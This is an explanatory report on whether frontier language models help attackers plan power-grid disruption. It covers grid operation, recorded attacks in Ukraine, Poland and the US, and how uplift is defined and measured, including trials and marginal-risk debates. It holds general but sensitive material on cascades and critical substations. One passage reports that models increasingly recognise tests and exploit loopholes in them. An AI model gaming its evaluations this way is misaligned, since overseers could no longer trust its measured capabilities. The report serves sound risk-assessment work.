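# Do frontier language models help attackers plan disruption of power grids?

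## How power grids are disrupted and what an attacker has to plan

Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. They can write software, interpret technical manuals and answer questions about electrical engineering, so developers and governments ask whether access to one makes an attacker better at planning to disrupt a power grid. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than the same attacker could without it. People disagree about the size of this uplift largely because they disagree about what holds attackers back. A model that answers expert questions could help a great deal if attackers mainly lack expertise. But if the main obstacle is getting into a particular company's network or learning how a particular site works, the model may add little to search engines, existing tools and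 hired help. Intruders have begun to use language models in real attacks, but most of the well-documented attacks on grids happened before capable models existed, so they mainly show what attackers could do without them.

### The grid and the computers that run it

Power plants generate electricity, transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, and distribution lines bring it to homes and businesses. Substations join the lines and change the voltage between them. According to Knake's Council on Foreign Relations memorandum *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, the United States has 55,000 substations and 3,300 utilities that run the system together.

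A substation holds transformers, switches, circuit breakers and relays. A relay measures conditions on a line or machine and trips a circuit breaker when the readings leave the safe range, disconnecting the equipment before it burns. This protects the equipment but can leave customers without power, especially when several faults happen at once.

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment. Operators in control rooms watch voltage, frequency and power flows. They can start reserve plants, reroute power and, as a last resort, disconnect some customers so that the rest keep their supply. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, defines stability as the system's ability to hold voltage and frequency within safe limits through sudden changes, such as the loss of a large generator.

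Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Within OT, an industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, sensors and operator software that runs one physical process, such as a substation. Information technology (IT) covers office systems such as email, billing and the website. An intruder can do a utility considerable harm without leaving IT. In October 2026 an intrusion disrupted billing and telephones at a Colorado electric cooperative, and a ransomware group claimed to have stolen data (Topping, 2026, *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado*). Two months later pro-Russian hackers defaced the website of Kyiv's electricity distributor while residents were relying on it to get through long blackouts. Russian military strikes had caused the blackouts, according to Antoniuk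 (2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*).

*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how early control systems ran in isolation on specialised hardware, which made them hard to reach. Utilities have since moved to cheaper devices that use ordinary network protocols and allow remote access, and companies can more easily connect their office networks to their control networks. These changes help attackers, but GAO cautioned that attacking grid control systems may require knowledge that an IT intrusion doesn't, since the systems often run software unfamiliar to ordinary IT staff. Supplying that knowledge is one way a language model could plausibly help an attacker.

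### Single failures, cascades and restoration

Power lines and generators often fail, and most customers never notice. Grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, which means they run the system so that it stays reliable after losing any one important element, such as a key generator or transmission line. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's report on the 2003 North American blackout, lists this criterion among the basic concepts of reliable operation.

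In September 2026, a short circuit at a substation near Cologne, which police treated as a deliberate act, took five German coal-fired units with a combined 4,200 megawatts offline. There was no general outage, according to ABC News' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026). Herbert Saurugg, a blackout specialist interviewed for The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case*, said that exhausting the grid's reserves would take several critical losses at the same time in different regions. He also warned that unrelated problems can coincide with an attack, so the same result isn't guaranteed next time.

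A cascading failure begins when a grid has no safety margin left. One element fails and the power it carried shifts onto its neighbours. Relays then disconnect the neighbours to prevent damage, and each disconnection makes the next more likely. Overload is the classic cause, but there are others. When mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025, voltage rose fast and generators disconnected one after another. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by the European transmission operators' association ENTSO-E, gives the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and uneven means of stabilising the system. The panel did not list an attack among the causes. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the cascade took about 90 seconds and that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16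 in Spain.

A small disruption in the right place might be enough to cause a cascade when the grid is already under strain. But predicting a cascade in advance is much harder for an outsider than explaining one afterwards was for the panel, which took ten months even with the operators' own data. The outsider would have worse data and no control over the weather or the state of the network.

Grids can also stop a cascade partway. Automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers to prevent total collapse, and a disturbed network can break into separate "islands", each with its own generation and demand. Christian Rehtanz, who heads an energy systems institute at the Technical University of Dortmund, told The Insider that the European grid has split this way repeatedly and that the sections kept running with only minor interruptions. He therefore considers a deliberate large-scale outage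 very difficult to cause. He adds that the more effort an attack needs, the more likely someone is to detect it during preparation.

How long an outage lasts matters as much as how many people lose power. The 2003 blackout hit an area of about 50 million people. Parts of the United States waited two days for power and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Knake puts the duration at four days and the losses at $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout did not cause widespread destruction of equipment, and operators can restore an intact grid in stages. If an event damages many substations, GAO estimates that full repair of the equipment could take months or years, though operators can often restore supply long before the repairs end. Utilities have days to position crews before a hurricane,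 but may have no warning of a cyberattack.

### The recorded attacks

The first well-documented blackout caused by hackers happened in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Intruders cut power at three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of one another, and about 225,000 customers lost supply. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports these figures from interviews with staff at the affected organisations. The investigators could not examine the technical evidence. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers. *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, by the law firm Hunton, summarises a review by grid and security specialists. It reports that the attackers began reconnaissance about six months before the attack and that the outage lasted several hours.

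The attackers also damaged systems, which CISA judged to be an attempt to slow the recovery. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in the case collection of the NATO-affiliated centre CCDCOE, records that this did not work very well because staff could go to the substations and run them by hand. Knake doubts that American utilities could switch to manual control so easily, since their operations are more complex and some newer equipment may not allow it.

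A year later Russian hackers struck a transmission substation and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The next confirmed case came in October 2022, when the Russian military hacking group Sandworm caused an outage in Ukraine that coincided with mass missile strikes on the country's infrastructure, as the security firm Mandiant reported in 2023. Mandiant did not publish how many customers lost power or for how long, so it is hard to tell how much the hacking added to the damage from the missiles. Missiles remain a much larger problem for Ukraine's grid than hacking. In early November 2026 Russian forces struck energy facilities more than 20 times in 24 hours and forced emergency outages in ten regions, according to the grid operator's statement in UA.News' *Today, the Russians carried out the largest-scale attack on the energy sector* (2026).

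On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers targeted more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by the national computer emergency team CERT Polska, describes the attackers' aim as purely destructive. The farms lost contact with the distribution operator but kept producing electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the destructive program when the attackers tried to start it. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped heavily with that of a known hacking group, which Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) describes as linked to Russia.

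In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed a parallel attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down a steam turbine, which interrupted the plant's combined production of heat and electricity. Operators reacted quickly, the stoppage was short, and the heat stayed on. Early coverage, including Help Net Security's, was therefore slightly wrong to conclude that the attacks had no effect on energy generation.

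Physical attacks need none of this sophistication. In April 2013 unknown attackers damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Repairs took almost a month, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a blackout. In December 2022 attackers damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some of them for four days. The attackers' skill mattered much less than whether the grid had enough other paths to carry the electricity, as it did around Metcalf but not in Moore County.

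By a rough estimate, the local sabotage in Moore County did harm on the same scale as the 2015 attack in Ukraine, which took a state's hackers months of work. The Ukrainian outage comes to 1.35 million customer-hours if all 225,000 customers were without power for six hours. The Moore County total is about 2.2 million if the average customer waited two days. Both durations are assumptions, but the totals would be on the same scale even if the assumptions were off by a fair amount.

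Most sabotage achieves less. A man in Washington State pleaded guilty in December 2026 to attacks he and accomplices had carried out four years earlier. The attacks damaged seven power stations, cut off about 8,592 people and cost some $911,000, according to OPB's *Washington man pleads guilty to string of power station attacks* (2026). Sabotage in Linz, Austria, left 20,000 households without power for an hour, which Krone's *We’ve never faced a threat like this before* compares to the effect of a big storm. An attack can do more harm when the grid is already weak. When one cut off three departments of Colombia in November 2026, the national operator blamed both the attack and the fragility left by other recent attacks, according to The Rio Times' *Colombia Blames Attack for Southern Blackout* (2026).

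### The parts of an attack

Each of these attackers had to choose a target and an effect, gain access, understand the particular site, cause the effect, and sustain it if a brief outage was not enough. Planning here means choosing the target and effect, and working out the steps, skills and resources needed, before taking any action. Execution covers everything from gaining access onwards.

An attacker's choice of effect determines nearly everything else in the plan. Cutting power to a neighbourhood for an evening and cutting it to a region for a week are both grid disruption, but they require different people, budgets and amounts of luck. Choosing the effect is purely a planning task, which an attacker can do at a desk.

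Gaining access is part of carrying out an attack, although deciding how to seek it is part of planning. A physical attacker has to reach the equipment, while a hacker has to enter a network and then, usually, cross from IT into OT. A good plan does not guarantee that either will gain access.

An attacker can learn how substations work in general before breaking in, but often only an intruder or an insider can find out how a given company has arranged its own equipment. In Ukraine, learning this took about six months. In Poland, the attackers stole operational information from the large plant over a long infiltration. At the wind and solar farms, according to CERT Polska's reconstruction, they planned the destruction only after they had got in. A plan written before access is therefore provisional, and an experiment that scores only such plans leaves out much of the thinking a real attack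 requires.

Execution means causing the effect and sustaining it, and attackers have often failed at this stage. The attackers in Poland had access to the large plant and knowledge of it, but failed at the last step. Earlier attackers in Ukraine caused an outage but could not sustain it because crews were able to work by hand. To prolong a blackout, an attacker has to overcome the repair effort as well as the equipment, and defenders can improvise too.

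### Who attacks

The attackers in these cases range from thieves to armies. Investigators say the men behind the Washington attacks cut the power to commit burglaries in the dark. OPB notes that the plea agreements do not connect them to extremists, though federal officials were warning at the time about neo-Nazi plots against the grid. Other saboteurs are ideological, such as the anarchist group that claimed responsibility for the arson that caused a large outage in Berlin in January 2026. Ransomware gangs want money, and attacking billing systems is often enough to extort it. States plan the furthest ahead and have caused nearly all blackouts by hacking so far.

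Soon after the second attack on Ukraine's grid, Knake judged that a major cyber operation against the US grid would need months of planning, significant resources and a team with broad expertise, so he saw states as the main threat. He doubted that a terrorist organisation would have both the intent and the means. He was more worried about criminal groups in the future, because they could use ransom money to buy skills they lacked.

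His argument also suggests that a language model might help, if it helps anyone, groups that have the intent and perhaps the money to cause more than one local outage but lack the engineers. States already employ these specialists, and a saboteur content with one local outage hardly needs any. A model's value to the groups in between depends on how much of the missing expertise it can supply and how much of the work they still couldn't do with its help.

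## What uplift means and how it is measured

To put a number on uplift, suppose an attacker succeeds with probability p₀ without a language model and p₁ with it. There are two common ways to state the difference:

- absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀
- uplift ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

The ratio between an attacker's chances of success with and without a model is, on its own, little guide to danger. An attacker who goes from 1% to 3% and one who goes from 30% to 90% have both tripled their chances, but the first has gained 2 percentage points and the second 60. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using absolute terms for this reason: a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. The ratio is also undefined when nobody succeeds without the model, because it would require dividing by zero.

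Researchers use the word "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve a person. Uplift can also be negative, although the word implies help, as when a model confidently gives an attacker wrong advice.

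Capability is what a model can do, and a capable model may give no uplift to someone who can already do the same thing. A model that interprets relay manuals perfectly adds little for an engineer who has worked with relays for years. Providing dangerous information is not enough to give uplift either, since the information may be available elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that language models can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but that the same information is on the internet. Observed harm also differs from uplift, because an attacker who used a model might have succeeded without it, and a model that would help attackers a great deal causes no harm if nobody with a motive uses it.

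Uplift can take several forms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift (each attack is more likely to succeed), volume uplift (attackers can launch more attacks) and target uplift (attackers can take on larger and better-defended victims). A model can also save attackers time or money, or make attacks possible for people who couldn't have attempted them before.

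Novices can gain more from a model in relative terms while experts gain more in absolute terms. If a novice's chance of success rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and an expert team's from 0.4 to 0.5, the novice's chance has increased tenfold and the team's by a quarter, but the team's absolute gain is about eleven times as large. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar argument about states, which may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but can combine a modest improvement with specialists and advanced equipment. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

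### A chain of stages and a budget of labour

A hypothetical attacker must complete four stages. Each probability below assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, so their product is the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. The language model helps only with planning.

| Stage | Without the model | With the model | Largest possible gain if this stage alone became certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 times |
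| Gaining access | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 times |
| Understanding the site | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 times |
| Causing and sustaining the effect | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Whole attempt | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | |

The model has tripled the attacker's chance of success, from about 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 1,100. The absolute increase is only 0.06 percentage points, and the attacker still fails more than 99.9% of the time.

A perfect plan would multiply the total by at most 3.3, while reliable access would multiply it by 20, because access was the weaker stage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, therefore suggests that developers identify the bottlenecks in an attack and focus on preventing help with those.

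The example assumes that a better plan has no effect on later stages, which is probably too strict. If the plan also raised the chance of access from 0.05 to 0.1, the attempt's overall chance of success would be 0.0018, six times the original figure. Murray and colleagues also multiply the probabilities of the stages, and they acknowledge that it is a simplification to treat each stage as either succeeding or failing and to assume that a single failure ends the attack. They sometimes set the success rate for reconnaissance and preparation at 100% and account for failures there by reducing the number of attempts per year. In such a model, help with planning would appear as more attempts or better odds at later stages, and a reader who looked only at the planning stage would see no uplift.

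Suppose a team can do every part of an operation but has limited time. The operation takes 50 person-months, including 2 for planning. A model that did all the planning without the team's help would save 4% of the team's time. The team could then mount about 4% more operations, but each would be no more likely to succeed.

So the same help triples the result in one case and barely matters in the other. States, which have their own engineers, are closer to the labour example. A criminal group without engineers is closer to the chain example, because its plan may be wrong without the model. Some operations fall in between. If only one person on the team can do the planning, two months of that person's time may be worth much more than 4% of the budget.

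This makes "meaningful" uplift hard to define. Company safety policies set thresholds in terms of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must judge what these words mean. Among the thresholds it lists, Microsoft's come closest to separating planning from execution. Its medium level covers models that partly automate tasks such as generic target identification and planning, but not execution, for low-skilled attackers. Its high level covers meaningful uplift to destructive attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The invented model could plausibly fit either level, depending on whether the assessor looks at the stage it improves or at the tripled chance of the whole attack.

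### From one attempt to expected harm

A probability per attempt leaves out how many people try and how much damage they do. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate risk from four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

If each success costs $100 million and the invented probabilities stay the same, ten groups that each try once a year would together cause expected harm of $300,000 a year without the model and $900,000 with it. Even with the model, they would succeed about once in 111 years. But with 1,000 groups that each try twice a year, the same gain per attempt raises expected successes from 0.6 to 1.8 a year and expected harm from $60 million to $180 million a year.

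If the model also doubled the number of groups, the harm would double again to $360 million. That is likely an overestimate, because newcomers would tend to be weaker than the groups already trying, and utilities would become more careful after repeated attacks. Also, nothing in the record of grid attacks suggests that a thousand groups are attempting anything so ambitious. The calculation is more relevant to local sabotage, which more people attempt.

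Most company thresholds concern help to people with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they generally don't address highly skilled attackers, who could do the most harm. It leaves open how to compare a small gain for many novices with a large gain for one strong group. The formula allows this comparison in principle, but using it requires an estimate of the number of attackers, which is one of the hardest quantities to know.

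### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a model adds compared with some baseline. Kapoor and colleagues made the idea central to the debate about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. They argued that people were disagreeing about these models partly because they were analysing different parts of the problem, and proposed that an analysis of misuse should:

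1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. establish how much risk exists without open-weight models;
3. establish what defences exist already;
4. look for evidence that the models add risk beyond this;
5. consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and judged six of them incomplete. Those six are not necessarily wrong, but none of them shows by itself that open-weight models have increased the risk to society.

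In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws and concluded that the marginal risk was low. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding at this with open-weight models. That conclusion has held up less well than the steps. By May 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) referred to the first real cases of attackers misusing AI.

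The framework's acknowledged limits are that it does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of. But its comparison of a model with existing resources is the right one for power grids. A model's ability to explain how a substation works is not enough to show uplift, since textbooks and public documents explain that too.

Critics object mainly to baselines that shift as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. Suppose ten models come out, each raising attackers' chances of success by 10% over the one before. Every developer could truthfully report a small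 marginal risk, but attackers' chances would end up 2.6 times as high as they were originally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects particularly to developers justifying each open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one.

A competitor's model is an even more awkward baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 considered risk relative to competitors. A company might, for example, relax its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that the added risk would then be small, and OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the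 rival. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can't reliably assess a rival's capabilities or safeguards from outside, and that an attacker might do more with two models together than with either alone. They also doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole concept of marginal risk, arguing that institutions use it to justify unacceptable risks. This seems right about some uses of the number, since a low marginal risk compared with last year's models isn't evidence that the total risk is tolerable. But it seems to go too far as an objection to calculating the number, because without a comparison we can't tell whether a model made any difference. To measure what models add to public sources, ordinary tools and hired skill, the appropriate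 baseline includes those resources but no models. A company deciding whether to release one more model may also need to know what the existing ones can do.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and other models, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for this.

### What each kind of evidence can show

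Researchers cannot cause a regional blackout to test whether a language model helps attackers. Only risk models cover the whole path from a language model's abilities to the damage, and they do so by combining data with expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes building the baseline from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. Such evidence is scarce for power grids because hackers have caused few confirmed blackouts.

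The rest has to come from experts. Murray and colleagues put only one scenario to human experts, approaching 43 and recruiting nine. The nine disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is a serious weakness because a tenfold error in the number of attackers produces a tenfold error in the expected harm. Murray and colleagues also included only scenarios where they expected AI to help, so their results can't show how often AI makes no difference. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. A more realistic use is to find out where experts disagree and what evidence would resolve the disagreement.

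Randomised trials are much better at establishing cause. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, then compare the groups. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run such studies, some of them on cybersecurity. One difficulty was finding suitable participants, since real attackers don't volunteer and students or professionals have different motives. Another was that a trial can cover only a few of the routes an attacker might take, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

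The group without the model is supposed to provide the baseline, but its members don't always work without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that they can use commercial chatbots after hours, and that search engines increasingly include AI-generated material. If models do help, both problems make the measured uplift too small. Participants' inexperience with AI can have the same effect. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that people who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might do much better after six months of practice.

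Small trials can easily miss real uplift. Suppose a model raises the share of people who complete a task from 30% to 40%. A trial needs about 350 people in each group to detect this by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). The median study in the interviews had 110 people in total. If researchers split them evenly into two groups, they would miss the effect about four times in five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a false-alarm risk of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the requirement to about 600 people per group, keeping the same 80% chance of detection.

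Testing the whole hypothetical four-stage attack would be impractical, because detecting the rise from 0.0003 to 0.0009 would take about 26,000 people in each group. Researchers therefore test single stages or easier tasks and have to infer the rest.

A "statistically insignificant" result from a small trial is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) even recommends that researchers give up on statistical power and instead describe in detail how a model changes people's work. Such descriptions could reveal which step the model made easier, which a success rate alone can't. But they don't measure the size of the uplift, and anyone setting a threshold needs at least a range.

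The choice of task can matter as much as the number of participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies from biology and related fields. In one, 57 novices who worked on a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without. In another, 153 novices did laboratory work, and researchers found no significant uplift on the main outcome but a modest benefit at intermediate steps. Models may well help more with planning than with execution, but the studies also differed in other ways, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such estimates directly.

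Tests of a model alone are cheaper and easier to repeat because they need no participants. They measure the model's capability, but whether that capability amounts to uplift depends on what the attacker could already do. A low score may reflect weak elicitation, meaning the testers failed to get the model's best performance, for instance because they gave it no software tools or too little time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a high score isn't fully trustworthy either.

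A capable model can look incapable when it refuses requests as harmful. To find out what models can do, AISI tests them with some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. That trial measured what people could get from the models with safeguards in place, whereas Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have a model's full capabilities. Both are reasonable to estimate, but the difference between the two results would partly reflect the safeguards. Developers can also change safeguards while a study is under way. A specialist preparing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests.

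Incident reports are the only evidence about real attackers and real targets. An investigator may be able to establish that an intruder used a model, and for which tasks, but not what the intruder would have done without it. The reports also cover only attacks that someone detected and chose to disclose. A developer can examine conversations on its own service, but normally cannot see how people use an open-weight model on their own computers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that relates AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. This would help, although the two could be correlated simply because skilled attackers adopt new tools first.

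All these results become outdated as models improve, and trials are the hardest to update because each new model requires new participants. Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026, found mostly insignificant uplift, and published it on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer models had solved all the same challenges in under an hour each, including those that almost no participant had solved. The models now ran as agents, which repeatedly use software tools and act on the results, so the improvement came partly from the models and partly from the way people used them. The challenges had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues think future tests will need them. Without defenders, even an up-to-date test doesn't measure how much models may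 help the people protecting a network.

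## What public sources already tell an attacker

An attacker without a language model can still use libraries and search engines or inspect sites in person, so any estimate of uplift depends on how much an attacker can learn that way. For power grids, an attacker can learn a lot about general engineering and where equipment is located, but much less about how a particular site works.

### What is public

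Engineering textbooks explain relays, transformers and control systems because every new engineer has to learn about them. Standards bodies publish communication protocols so that equipment from different manufacturers works together. Grid companies also disclose a good deal about their own networks because the law requires it. The German transmission operator 50Hertz told a parliamentary hearing that planning procedures and environmental assessments often put detailed maps, technical parameters and line routes online permanently, with no effective limits on access, according to Volksstimme's *Wie verletzlich ist die deutsche Infrastruktur?*

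Investigators add to the public record after each serious failure. The official reports on the 2003 blackout and on the attacks in Ukraine and Poland are fairly detailed because other operators need to learn from them. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK for ICS, a catalogue that sorts the behaviour of known intruders in industrial control systems by what they were trying to achieve. Defenders use it to check what they could detect. Attackers can read it too, but it describes what others did elsewhere and doesn't give them a plan for a new site.

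### RAND's attempt to value it

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies began restricting maps and data on their websites, hurriedly and with little guidance. *Mapping the Risks*, a 2004 RAND report, examined whether such material would help an attacker. RAND researchers identified 465 federal programmes, offices and initiatives that published geospatial information, which describes the location and features of places. From these they picked 629 databases that looked likely to contain something sensitive, 114 of them on energy.

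RAND's data specialists at first thought that 493 of the databases (78%) might be relevant to an attacker. Targeting specialists then compared the contents with what attackers would need and reduced the number to 36 (5.7%). Only four (0.6%) held useful information that wasn't readily available elsewhere, and agencies had already withdrawn those or put them behind passwords. The researchers found no database that was essential to an attacker.

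The fall from 493 to 36 is a reason to be careful when judging a language model's answers. Material about critical infrastructure tends to look less dangerous once someone considers what an attacker would do with it.

RAND's researchers distinguished choosing a target from planning the attack. They found abundant information for choosing a target but little for planning, which requires details such as a site's internal layout and current security. For those details, attackers would rely more on direct observation, technical publications and people who knew similar plants. RAND also expected attackers to settle for a plan that was good enough and to change the target or method to suit what they knew. This flexibility makes secrecy less effective, but it also means an attacker who would accept almost any target gains little from better data.

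These rankings are rough judgements that RAND's analysts made more than twenty years ago. The study also left out anything an attacker might learn by combining data from different sources. RAND made an exception to its fairly reassuring conclusion for information that reveals choke points in a major power grid that are not obvious or widely known, and two later disputes were about this kind of information.

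### Predicting a cascade from public data

*Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid* (Wang and Rong, 2009) modelled how failures might spread from one part of the grid to others. *DHS Reviewing Report on Vulnerability in West Coast Power Grid* (Vijayan, 2009) reported that Wang, a network analyst in China, had used publicly available information, and that the US Department of Homeland Security was looking at the work. Vijayan described a threat to the West Coast, but in March 2010 the military strategist Larry Wortzel told a congressional committee that the paper showed how to cause "a cascading failure of the entire U.S.", according to the Benton Institute's *Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in US*. Wang replied that his emphasis was on protecting the grid, according to Slashdot's *Chinese Researcher Says US Power Grid Is Vulnerable, Strategist Overreacts*.

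Wang's intentions matter less here than whether the prediction was right. The model was topological, which means that it treated the grid as a set of points joined by lines. In many such models, when a point fails, its load moves to the nearest neighbours. Electricity doesn't behave like that. It divides among all the available routes according to their electrical properties. A common approximation is:

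power flowing from i to j = (θᵢ − θⱼ) ÷ Xᵢⱼ

Here θ is the voltage phase angle at each point, and X is the reactance of the line, roughly how strongly it opposes alternating current. Suppose two routes carry 400 megawatts from a power plant to a city, and one has three times the reactance of the other. The route with lower reactance carries 300 megawatts and the other carries 100. A map shows the two lines but not how the power divides between them. After a failure, the power may move to lines some distance away while a nearby line carries nothing.

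Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared the two approaches in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, using 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America and a standard test network. They removed up to ten points at a time, at random or by one of four deliberate strategies, and measured the damage in three ways. The two topological measures were the average distance between points and the share of generators each point could still reach. The third measure was the size of the blackout in a simulation that used the equation above, disconnected overloaded lines and rebalanced supply and demand.

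Averaged over many simulations, the measures showed similar trends, and deliberate attacks generally did more damage than random failures. But the most damaging strategy was different for each measure. In individual simulations, the correlation between lost connections and blackout size was only 0.477, so lost connections accounted for about 23% of the variation in blackout size. Many failures that hardly affected connections led to very large blackouts. The simulations also didn't support Wang and Rong's prediction that attacks on minor points would cause disproportionately large failures, although the two teams measured load differently. Hines complained in Power Magazine that some modellers had "ignored the physics of how things actually work".

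The simulations by Hines and colleagues suggest that an attacker who plans from a map can easily choose the wrong target and have no way of knowing it. They don't support the stronger claim in ScienceDaily (2010) that terrorists would find it hard to bring down the US grid, since some of the simulated attacks caused large blackouts. Hines and colleagues had data that a map doesn't show, obtained through a restricted federal process with the real locations removed, and their simulation was still a simplification. A language model could explain to an attacker why planning from a map fails, but it couldn't supply the reactances, the relay settings or the power flows on the day of the attack.

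### The leaked analysis and the rules on secrecy

In 2013, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the high-voltage grid in the United States, identified critical substations and simulated their loss. The results reached the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2014 that a simultaneous attack on as few as nine substations could black out the country, as Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014) recounts. The newspaper did not name the critical substations, but FERC still called the publication of other sensitive details "highly irresponsible" in a statement reproduced in StopPATH WV's *FERC says Wall Street Journal is irresponsible*.

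The Department of Energy's inspector general at first thought the analysis should have been secret, but the department's classification officials later decided it was unclassified. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) gives their reasons. The analysis assumed peak demand, the failure of every safety system and no ability to restore the lost substations. Even then, the officials expected the grid to break into "islands of power" rather than fail completely.

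This is less reassuring than it sounds because the officials relied partly on FERC's staff, who by then had to explain how they had handled the document. The staff called the scenarios hypothetical and based on public documents. A year earlier, FERC had presented the same scenarios to industry and government as potentially devastating, so either those presentations overstated the danger or the staff's later account understated it.

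FERC's former chairman maintained that the information came from public sources, but the inspector general found that the analysis rested on industry and FERC modelling. If the chairman was right, a team of specialists could derive a list of critical substations from public documents, though an amateur might not be able to. Newspaper readers learned that a short list might exist, but not which substations were on it, which an attacker would need to know.

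US rules protect detailed information about energy infrastructure as critical energy or electric infrastructure information (CEII). FERC's definition, as reproduced by The Black Vault, covers specific engineering, vulnerability or design information that could help someone plan an attack, is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and reveals more than a facility's location. This roughly matches RAND's finding that locations are mostly public but detailed design and vulnerability information is scarce.

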